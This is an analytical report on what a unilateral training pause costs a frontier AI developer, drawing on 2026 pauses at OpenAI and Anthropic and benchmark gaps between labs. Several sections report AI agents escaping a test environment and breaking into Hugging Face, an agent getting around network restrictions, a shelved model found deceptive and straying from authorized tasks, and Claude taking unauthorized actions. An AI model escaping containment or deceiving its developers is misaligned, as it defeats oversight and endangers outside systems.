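# What It Costs a Frontier AI Developer to Pause Alone

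## What a pause is and how a frontier developer makes its money

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Training turns data and computing power ("compute") into a working model. In a unilateral pause, one developer halts some or all of its frontier training while its rivals continue. Campaigners have asked for a general halt since at least 2023. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held back part of their training for weeks at a time, citing safety. A developer that pauses may lose customers, income, staff and its rank among its rivals, but it also saves some money and frees some machines. The balance depends heavily on what it stops.

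As of December 2026, the leading American developers are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* names the same four. xAI now belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, which has been a listed company since June, according to Parekh (2026) in *Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX’s AI Profit*. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. Meta also trains large models, as do several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. The Chinese companies often publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

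### From data to a paying customer

Training begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program or finding a fact, and a scoring system rewards it for doing them well. Many of these tasks require the model to run code or use other software. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists reinforcement learning runs among the company's highest-risk work because they can put a capable model in contact with tools, sensitive systems and networks.

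Testing comes next, though it overlaps with training. Staff measure what the model can do and try to make it misbehave. The developer then releases the model and starts earning money from it through inference, which means running the finished model to answer users. Some customers subscribe to a chatbot, while others connect their own software to the model through an interface called an API and pay according to use.

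Every stage before release is pure expense. Developers also run their own models internally to write code, carry out experiments and test other models. This inference brings in no money directly, but halting it slows research even if no customer notices.

### What a pause can stop

In its November 2026 halt, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and assigned more than 100 technical employees to safety work, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Its current models stayed on sale, and the rest of its research and development continued, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). A delay in pretraining takes the longest to reach customers because reinforcement learning, testing and release all come after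 it.

Reinforcement learning is a stage closer to a model's commercial release. In August OpenAI halted it for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold for longer while it trained and evaluated at smaller scale. Even then, the effect on sales was not immediate. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company still expected to launch new models soon and that the halt would affect later releases, according to 刘 (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

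Neither company stopped all capability research, which would be a much larger step. That research includes small experiments to find better training methods. A developer that halts only its big runs can continue these experiments and apply what it learns when the big runs resume, which makes up for some of the lost time. If it halts the experiments too, it can't make up that time.

In a release pause, the developer keeps a finished or nearly finished model from customers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, separates this from a halt to development. When a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI withholds it from release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A release pause probably hurts revenue sooner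 than any other kind, since the developer has already paid for the training and the product is ready to sell. But it damages capability the least, because staff can keep studying and working with the model.

A pause can also cover a developer's internal use of its models. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones. OpenAI went further in July, after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It halted frontier-model inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then resumed work one workload at a time.

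Company leaders tend to avoid calling any of this a "pause". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers "pacing", which *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) distinguishes from halting training or technical progress. His November essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", referring to a halt to the technology as a whole. A company that leaves one stage of training idle for six weeks is doing something much smaller, but it is still pausing unilaterally, because its rivals keep training and it bears the cost of the difference.

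### The cycle that pays for the next model

A frontier developer's business is a cycle. A better model attracts new customers and leads existing ones to use it for more of their work. Customers pay for inference, and the developer spends that revenue, together with money from investors, on compute to train the next model.

Anthropic said in its October prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, that its ability to build and run frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In the second quarter of 2026, the company spent $5.6 billion on compute and took in $11.6 billion of revenue. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the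 third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year.

Revenue does not always cover a developer's costs. In the same second quarter, OpenAI took in $6.7 billion and made an operating loss of $12.3 billion, according to the investors' figures that 刘 reports. Its next models therefore depend heavily on people willing to fund losses now for profits later. Anthropic has raised money on a similar scale, with a stock market debut that brought in $81 billion, the largest sum on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

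A training pause breaks this circle at one point, where compute is used to train the next model. For a while, customers go on using the models already on sale, and the developer can go on improving the products built around them. When OpenAI halted training again in September, the halt applied only to internal development, and ChatGPT and the public API ran as usual, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 (2026).

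The damage then spreads through the rest of the cycle. The next model arrives late, and in the meantime a rival may release a better one. Some customers then switch to the rival or give it their new projects. With less revenue, the developer can buy less compute for the model after that. Most of the cost depends on how long each step takes, which is an empirical question. A developer with a comfortable lead and customers who rarely switch could finish a short pause before customers start to leave.

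Investors may react to a pause faster than customers, who pay for what a model can do today. Shareholders pay for profits they expect years from now, and they can revise that expectation on the morning of the announcement. If the company runs at a loss, a fall in investors' confidence could shrink its compute budget well before any customer leaves. This matters less for a company that finances itself from its own revenue.

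### Counting the cost

The net cost of a pause to the firm that makes it is the sum of five losses minus three gains:

**Net cost = (revenue lost + growth forgone + idle equipment + staff lost + position lost) − (spending saved + compute put to other use + trust gained)**

| Term | What it covers | Can one state it in money? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost | Existing customers who leave or spend less | Yes, from the accounts, if one can tell the pause from other causes |
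| Growth forgone | Extra sales the delayed model would have brought, minus the compute to train it | Only as an estimate, since nobody observes sales that never happened |
| Idle equipment | Compute set aside for the halted training, at its full price | Yes, from contracts |
| Staff lost | People who leave because of the pause | Partly: hiring costs and pay, but hardly what the leavers knew |
| Position lost | A lower rank that outlasts the period of the count | Not directly; researchers measure the distance in index points or months |
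| Spending saved | Bills the developer can cancel or put off | Yes |
| Compute put to other use | The worth of whatever the freed machines do instead | Yes for sales to customers, no for most safety research |
| Trust gained | Customers, recruits and officials who think better of the company | No |

Some of these terms overlap unless they are defined precisely, and most of the overlap involves compute. Suppose a developer rents chips for $100 million a month under a contract it cannot cancel, and a month of training on them would have led to $250 million in extra sales. (The figures are invented.) Growth forgone is the extra sales minus the chip rent, or $150 million, and idle equipment is the $100 million rent. If the chips sit idle, the pause costs the total of $250 million. If the developer uses them for inference instead and earns an extra $60 million from customers, the net cost falls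 to $190 million. If it could cancel the contract, it would save the $100 million rent, and the net cost would be $150 million.

Real contracts look closer to the kind a developer cannot cancel. Forlini estimates that Anthropic has committed to between $542 billion and $567 billion of future compute and infrastructure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, arrives at roughly $800 billion from the same prospectus. On either total, Anthropic would still owe most of the money if it paused for a few weeks. The pause would therefore probably save little, and being able to use the machines to serve customers matters more. Anthropic has software that distributes work among different chips and cloud providers, which should make it easier to switch training capacity to customer use.

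Some expenses that arise during a pause should not be counted as costs of the pause. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research, and it estimates that monitoring takes up roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers. The delays are part of the cost of the pause, but the monitoring continues after training resumes and a company could adopt it without pausing, so it is better counted as a cost of stricter safeguards.

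Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, which treats revenue and position as separate losses. Position also matters apart from sales, he writes, because a leading company has more power to pull its rivals toward safer practices. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. If that reading is right, a few months' delay could cost far more than a few months' sales.

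The evidence on trust is weaker. Amodei reports that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that the same is sometimes true of customers. He is a chief executive describing his own company's appeal, and he gives no figures. The claim is still plausible, and because AI developers compete hard for a small number of researchers, even a modest effect on hiring could be worth a lot.

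A company's legal form can also affect how much weight it gives to the unpriced terms. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) tells investors that the company must balance their financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its directors may therefore accept a financial loss that the directors of an ordinary company would find harder to defend, although the legal form does not make the loss smaller.

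### Alone or together

Most of the losses in the sum depend on what rivals do. Customers leave for a better model only if someone else has built one. Staff who want to train frontier models can move only if another company is doing so, and a developer's rank cannot fall if its rivals pause too. A pause shared by all developers would therefore avoid most of the loss of revenue, staff and position. The loss from idle equipment would remain, along with part of the growth forgone, because customers everywhere would wait longer for better models. Some of the trust gained would disappear, since no company would stand out for its restraint.

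Amodei relies on this difference to argue that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This holds only among the developers that slow down. If the American companies slow down and the Chinese ones do not, the Americans keep their positions relative to one another but can still lose customers to Chinese models.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition for an international framework to slow AI development. The signatories cite "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company can slow down alone. Both Axios and Martin compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stop. The comparison assumes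 that stopping alone costs a company more than it brings in. That may well be true for a year-long pause but not for a two-week one, and neither article estimates the cost.

The companies' conduct is hard to reconcile with the strict version of the game. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run with no matching promise from its rivals, about a month after Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that the company would not slow its training unless the whole industry did.

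## The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their training four times, and OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October. The first three halts followed incidents in which AI agents got around their restrictions. Anthropic describes the fourth, its November delay, as a precaution. These cases are the closest thing to direct evidence of what a pause costs a frontier developer, but the evidence is thin because neither company appears to have published a dollar loss for any of them.

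| Case | What stopped | What went on | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release; the largest planned run | Smaller runs, most other research, customer products | Two weeks; longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic, summer | Some training of unreleased models; work on new product features | Training the company considered essential | Several weeks |
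| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool-using inference on its newest models | ChatGPT and the API | September 20 to October 1 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | Sales of the existing models | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Sales of current models, other research | At least six weeks, into January |

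### OpenAI's slowdown in August

OpenAI could stop work in August much faster than it could restart it. Some of the research jobs it had halted after its agents' break-in in July restarted under new controls, while others needed changes first. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, which it had not yet released, might meet its Critical threshold for cyberattack skills, so Astra jobs then needed the company's strictest security. When OpenAI publicly described the slowdown on August 18, many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Safety and alignment jobs moved first, so the work that makes models more capable probably waited longest.

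The two weeks that OpenAI announced cover only the halt in reinforcement learning, so they understate the interruption. Forkast quotes Mia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president of research, as saying, "We are very far from everything running back to normal." The largest planned run was still on hold on August 26, according to The Rundown AI.

OpenAI continued smaller training runs and its work on customer products during the pause, Fortune (2026) reported in August. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* describes a halt to one part of high-risk training and testing that left most research and releases unaffected.

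OpenAI's August post mentions "great cost and delays" and "substantial engineering work" but gives no dollar amount, no count of idle chips and no estimate of how late its next models would be. Its only figure is the 20% monitoring overhead, which is not a cost of the pause itself and which OpenAI said varies substantially from one job to another.

OpenAI began rolling out a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in the first days of September, according to a later report in Fortune (2026), about two weeks after it had announced the slowdown. It may have planned an earlier date, but any delay to this model was too short to leave a conspicuous gap in its releases. The effect Altman expected on later models is harder to see from outside the company.

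Demand for Astra then exceeded OpenAI's computing capacity. By September 11, the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 plan, to preserve capacity for existing ones, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Because OpenAI was turning subscribers away for lack of compute, it was not obviously losing sales for lack of a good model, and its revenue in those weeks would be a poor guide to what the slowdown cost. The shortage also made every idle chip expensive, because paying customers were waiting for capacity. Whether OpenAI used any of its halted training capacity to serve customers is unknown.

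### Anthropic's pause the same summer

Anthropic revealed around the start of September that it had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, traces the decision to two incidents that came to light in late July. The company hasn't given exact dates, but its pause probably overlapped with OpenAI's.

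Anthropic also diverted staff from their usual work. It moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams and gave pretraining researchers safety and security work, while product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work, so Anthropic could not know in advance how much engineering time it would lose.

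Pausing feature work as well affected more of the business than pausing training alone would have. New features attract customers and give existing ones reasons to stay, and product engineers can usually deliver them much faster than researchers can deliver a new model. A long pause in feature work could therefore reduce sales sooner than a delay in training would.

Only part of that loss came from the pause, however. Nolan dates the start of the transfer of the 150 engineers to April, about three months before the summer's incidents became known, although the 北京商报 report presents the transfer as a remedy for them. Anthropic had evidently decided by April that its security needed more people. It would have lost some of the product work even without pausing training.

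### A second halt and a shelved model at OpenAI

On September 20 an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during a test. The company's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报. OpenAI rated the incident as less serious than the earlier ones, but still halted training, testing and tool-using inference on its latest generation of models until October 1. The new safeguards had sped up detection without removing the need for a halt. If each small incident stops the newest models for eleven days, a company with several a year could lose more time to them than to one long pause.

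OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the agent had misbehaved. It said it would start over, with more measures to keep the model from straying beyond its task. This loss differs from that of idle equipment because the company had already used the compute and had no finished model to show for it. Researchers keep what they learned, but the company has to pay for the training again.

The pause did not cause all of this cost. The run had produced a model that broke out of its restrictions even though its training penalized such behavior. If OpenAI had continued, it might have had to discard the model later, after spending more on it. The pause may even have saved money, though OpenAI has not disclosed how far the run had got.

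Experts who spoke to the Russian radio station Business FM in September doubted that OpenAI would cede time to its competitors, and suspected it was seeking publicity. They had no inside knowledge of the training schedule, but the discarded run is some evidence against them, since a company seeking only publicity would not need to start over.

On September 28, during the halt, news came that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. OpenAI attributed this release pause to the model's behavior, not to the halt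 in training.

OpenAI had planned to release a new Astra model in October, but it released none between early September and November, when the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out. Shortly before that, on November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI reported on November 17 that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it.

On that measure, OpenAI lost the lead for little more than a week. Shelving the model could still have been expensive, because OpenAI had already paid to train GPT-6.1 Astra and gave up whatever new business it would have brought in during October and early November. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product for companies that want to hand it their work. If OpenAI had released it, some of the extra sales might have led to complaints, cancellations or worse. The sales OpenAI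 gave up were those of a flawed model, which would probably have been lower than those of a sound one.

### Anthropic's delayed pretraining run

Anthropic's November delay is the clearest case of a company slowing down by choice. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard for its next generation of models than it had at the time, both in alignment and in the security of its model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run. No incident had forced the decision. Ortutay reported that Amodei also said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

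He wrote that losing six weeks is "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If these figures are taken at face value and Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would be almost half of its lead. Six weeks would be roughly 12% to 23% of a lead of six to twelve months over a Chinese developer.

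Those shares are based on Anthropic making no progress during the delay, which is too pessimistic. Its other research continues, and better methods or more chips could make the delayed run faster or more productive. But the loss grows if rivals are speeding up or the delay runs past January. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Ortutay. At that rate, Anthropic would make as much progress in six weeks now as it did in twelve weeks in 2025.

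Anthropic also reassigned staff. If 100 technical employees spent the whole six weeks on safety, Anthropic would have diverted 600 person-weeks, or roughly twelve years of one person's work. That's a small share of what a company with thousands of employees does in six weeks, but headcount may be misleading, because a few researchers who know how to run a frontier pretraining run could matter more than a hundred engineers who don't. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, counted the transfer of researchers from capability work to safety among several costly steps that the headline about a delay leaves out.

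Anthropic has held back releases as well as training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists pausing model launches among the voluntary practices that Amodei described. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given some models to selected partners first, according to Axios. A developer loses less by doing this than by withholding a model entirely, since the partners may pay for it and the developer learns how it performs in real use.

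One reason to discount Amodei's account is that he wants other companies and the government to follow, so he has an interest in making the sacrifice look large. Another is that outsiders cannot easily tell whether the run would have started on time without the pause, since late chips or an unfinished data set could also have delayed it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) responds to Amodei's broader claim that Anthropic has given up revenue and lead for its mission. He says that the company sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term disadvantage and sometimes does not, and that at other times events force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

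Still, some details of the delay would be odd in a publicity exercise. Amodei named the stage of training, the original month and the new one, and he left open a longer delay. Outsiders could check the schedule if Anthropic allowed it, since METR's researchers had reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff only weeks earlier.

### What Anthropic said about slowing down alone

Anthropic's earlier documents took the opposite position. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus to mean that the company would slow its training only if the whole industry did. Anthropic's revised safety policy, quoted by PC Gamer, defends that position by arguing that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued without them, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The least careful companies would then set the pace for everyone, and the developer that paused could no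 longer do useful safety research.

That argument concerns the public as well as the firm, but it depends on a commercial loss. A developer loses its ability to do safety research only if the pause deprives it of the models, money or people needed for that research. A six-week pause seems unlikely to do that much harm. By Amodei's own figures, a developer with a lead of a few months would still be narrowly ahead at the end of it.

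About a month after the prospectus, Anthropic slowed down alone. The small size of the step probably explains most of the apparent reversal, since a company can refuse to leave the race and still delay one run. A prospectus is also weak evidence of a promise, because companies write it to tell investors about the business and its risks, and they can change their plans afterward. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic thinks it can tolerate a six-week pause, but much weaker evidence that it has changed its mind about long ones.

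Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading. It had just raised $81 billion, so it could fund its next models even if investors disliked the news. A company still trying to raise that money would have taken a bigger risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement.

Amodei did name one condition under which Anthropic would go much further. He believes that AI can be built safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic would decide for itself whether that condition had been met, and investors have no threshold they could use to estimate when the company might incur the full cost.

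OpenAI's leaders also prefer to coordinate with rivals. At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies, according to Siddiqui. On November 30, the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed shared safety standards while calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". OpenAI's framework also allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, as The Rundown AI notes. A company with such a clause can pause without committing to let rivals overtake it, but those rivals then have less reason to trust that the pause will last.

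### How much the cases can prove

The pauses were too short for most of the damage to show. Anthropic has not begun pretraining its delayed model, so any lost sales will probably not appear until well into 2027. No loss is visible as of December 2026, as one would expect whether the delay is cheap or expensive.

Both companies halted some training over the summer, probably at the same time, which would have kept either from gaining much ground on the other. In the fall, OpenAI's halt and shelved model came before Anthropic's delay, so each company lost time in turn. Google, xAI and the Chinese developers may have gained on both, but a comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic would not show that. A company that paused while all its main rivals continued would probably lose more than these two did.

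Self-reported costs are hard to correct for bias because the companies had reasons both to exaggerate and to understate them. Nolan notes that both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares at valuations around a trillion dollars and seemed to be competing over which took safety more seriously. A costly pause looks more sincere to the public, but investors would rather hear that it cost little. A vague phrase such as "great cost" suits both audiences.

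A developer that chooses when to pause can pick a time when it has little to lose, such as just after a release or before an expensive run begins. Anthropic's delay fits this pattern because Claude Fable 5.2 had just come out. The earlier halts fit it less well because incidents determined when they happened. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. A pause on a fixed schedule could come at a worse time, with a large run half finished and a rival's release a week away. The 2026 cases provide no measurement of how much a developer would lose by pausing then.

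## How far apart the developers are and how fast a paused one falls behind

How much ground a developer loses by pausing depends on how fast its rivals improve, which outsiders can estimate from benchmark results. A common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

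### Turning points into months

The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI obtained this rate by fitting a straight line to the thirteen models since then that set a record on release. Dividing a gap by the rate turns points into time:

**Lag in months = gap in points ÷ 14 × 12**

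A developer that pauses therefore falls behind by about 1.2 points a month. At that rate, OpenAI's eleven-day halt in September comes to 0.4 points, Anthropic's six-week delay comes to 1.6, and a six-month pause would come to 7.

The same division converts the gap between two companies into months. In October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared the best score, 169 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174 on November 9. Its five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra equals a little over four months of average progress, yet GPT-6.2 Astra roughly closed the gap in about a week. A four-month lead means that the industry, at its average pace, takes four months to add that many points. A rival can catch up sooner if it is about to release a model that already has most of them.

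The index is too imprecise to show a short pause. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a width equal to about five and a half months of progress. Scores also change as new results come in. Lee reports 166 points for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but by late October its score was 169, a difference equal to eleven weeks of progress. Errors probably cancel in part when two models are scored on the same tests, but a delay of 1.6 points would still be very hard to detect.

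The rate could also be out of date. Epoch AI's trend line gives 168 for mid-November, so Fable 5.2 was six points above it, at the top of the range Epoch AI considered likely. One model is weak evidence of a faster trend, but if the frontier were now moving twice as fast, a six-week delay would put a developer 3.2 points behind.

Another measure of progress is the time horizon, developed by the evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how many hours the task would take a human expert. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits a curve to METR's data and finds that the horizon of closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, doubles every 5.5 months. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. If a developer had paused at that level, rivals following the trend would have reached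 about 14 hours after six weeks and more than 25 after six months.

### How long a lead lasts

Averages don't show that developers release models in steps. A company that pauses can keep its rank for two months because nobody else releases anything better, or lose it in the first week. Twelve models set a record on the index between September 2024 and April 2026, ten from OpenAI and two from Google. Epoch AI's release dates allow a rough estimate of how soon another company's model would have passed each one if its developer had released nothing more.

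The median is 103 days. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the shortest run, 16 days, and OpenAI's o3 the longest, 216.

| Time without a new model | Points lost at 14 a year | Growth in rivals' time horizon | Record models a rival had passed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 0.4 | 5% | 0 of 12 |
| Six weeks | 1.6 | 19% | 3 of 12 |
| Three months | 3.5 | 46% | 4 of 12 |
| Six months | 7 | 113% | 11 of 12 |
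| One year | 14 | 354% | 12 of 12 |

The most useful result in the table is the difference between a three-month and a six-month pause. A leader that stopped for three months would have kept its place two times in three, while one that stopped for six months would almost always have lost it. The sample is only twelve cases, and some of these models led or trailed by less than a point. The count also assumes that rivals would have released the same models on the same dates whatever the leader did. It favors the pausing company by starting each pause on the day of a record release, before rivals have had time to respond.

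The lead has changed hands between companies 12 times since GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, according to the data website Globaia, or about once every three to four months. Leads used to last longer. GPT-4 held first place for almost a year, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the longest run so far.

### Where the developers stand

In mid-August 2026, before the autumn's releases, the best public models of the main developers stood as follows on Epoch AI's index.

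| Developer | Best model | Score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
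| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

Amodei has said that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That describes OpenAI and Anthropic well, and Google loosely. Meta and xAI were further back, no closer to the front than the best Chinese developers. If a company in first or second place pauses, its loss of rank depends mostly on one rival. The others would need several months of progress, or a very good release, to affect its rank.

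Google had such a release in October. Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, three points behind the leaders, which cut Google's lag to about two and a half months. OpenAI and Anthropic had both halted some training over the summer, which may have helped Google catch up. Any ground it gained from the pauses was gone four weeks later, when Fable 5.2 put Argon eight points behind, a lag of almost seven months. Google has since released Gemini 4 Neon, which *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls an impressive improvement but still overrated.

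The ranking also differs by field. Lee found that when GPT-6 Astra came out, it led the general index and set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. Kan and colleagues tested the November models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, but they too found it weak at software engineering. A developer whose customers are mostly programmers could lose the general lead but keep the lead in software engineering that its customers care about, or the reverse.

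Estimates of the distance to open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, vary more. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the time since a public closed model first reached the same score on a general index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By this method, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on December 3, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day after that because Moonshot released nothing better. A paused developer's lag grows in the same way from the day a rival passes it.

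Epoch AI's figures are a little higher, with an average lag since January of four months, or 8 points, compared with three months and 7 points in its October 2025 analysis. At 14 points a year, 8 points should take almost seven months rather than four, probably because the two methods start counting at different moments. Looking back from the day a follower catches up gives a short lag, while the gap in points keeps growing until the follower's next release. Either figure is defensible if it isn't mixed with the other.

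The gap is wider in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October, with 160 points against 171 for the leaders, which put it six to seven months behind. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier estimated a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says this is narrower than the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025. Outside cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, and Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months on METR's time horizon.

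Tests that developers can see in advance may make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public, and eight to ten months where they are private. If the private tests are the better guide, the leaders have more time to pause than Raschka's 93 days suggests. Other measures suggest they have less. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index, second only to Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53.

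The gap also shows no steady trend to extrapolate. Dborin's *Prediction* assumed the gap would keep shrinking and forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026, but Raschka found a gap of three months for that date.

### The models nobody outside can test

All of these figures describe released models. A developer's best trained model can be well ahead of anything it sells, so the gap between companies' released models can differ from the gap between the best models they have trained. Raschka notes that developers may have reached a given score earlier with private models.

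Anthropic is the clearest example. It sells Claude Fable 5 as a version of its more powerful Mythos class "made safe for general use". *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent evaluators couldn't score Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic didn't release it to the public. Fable 5's own score was also uncertain, because safeguards passed about 8% of the tasks to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 when Artificial Analysis tested the model before its launch. Linford (2026) reported in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that in early November a research system proved a quantum computing conjecture from 2008 with the help of an unreleased Anthropic model. That model may have been a version of the one Anthropic released two days later, or something stronger.

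A release pause widens only the released gap, so the company looks further behind than it is and can recover its rank on the day it releases its model. A halt in pretraining starts to widen the trained gap immediately, but the public index won't show the loss until the date the missing model would have come out. A developer with a strong model in reserve can also release it during the halt and appear not to have slowed.

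Public rankings are therefore a poor guide to how far the delay sets Anthropic back. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that the company had just finished pretraining some models and would use the six weeks for the later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. If so, the delay sets Anthropic back very little.

### Why rivals close a gap quickly or slowly

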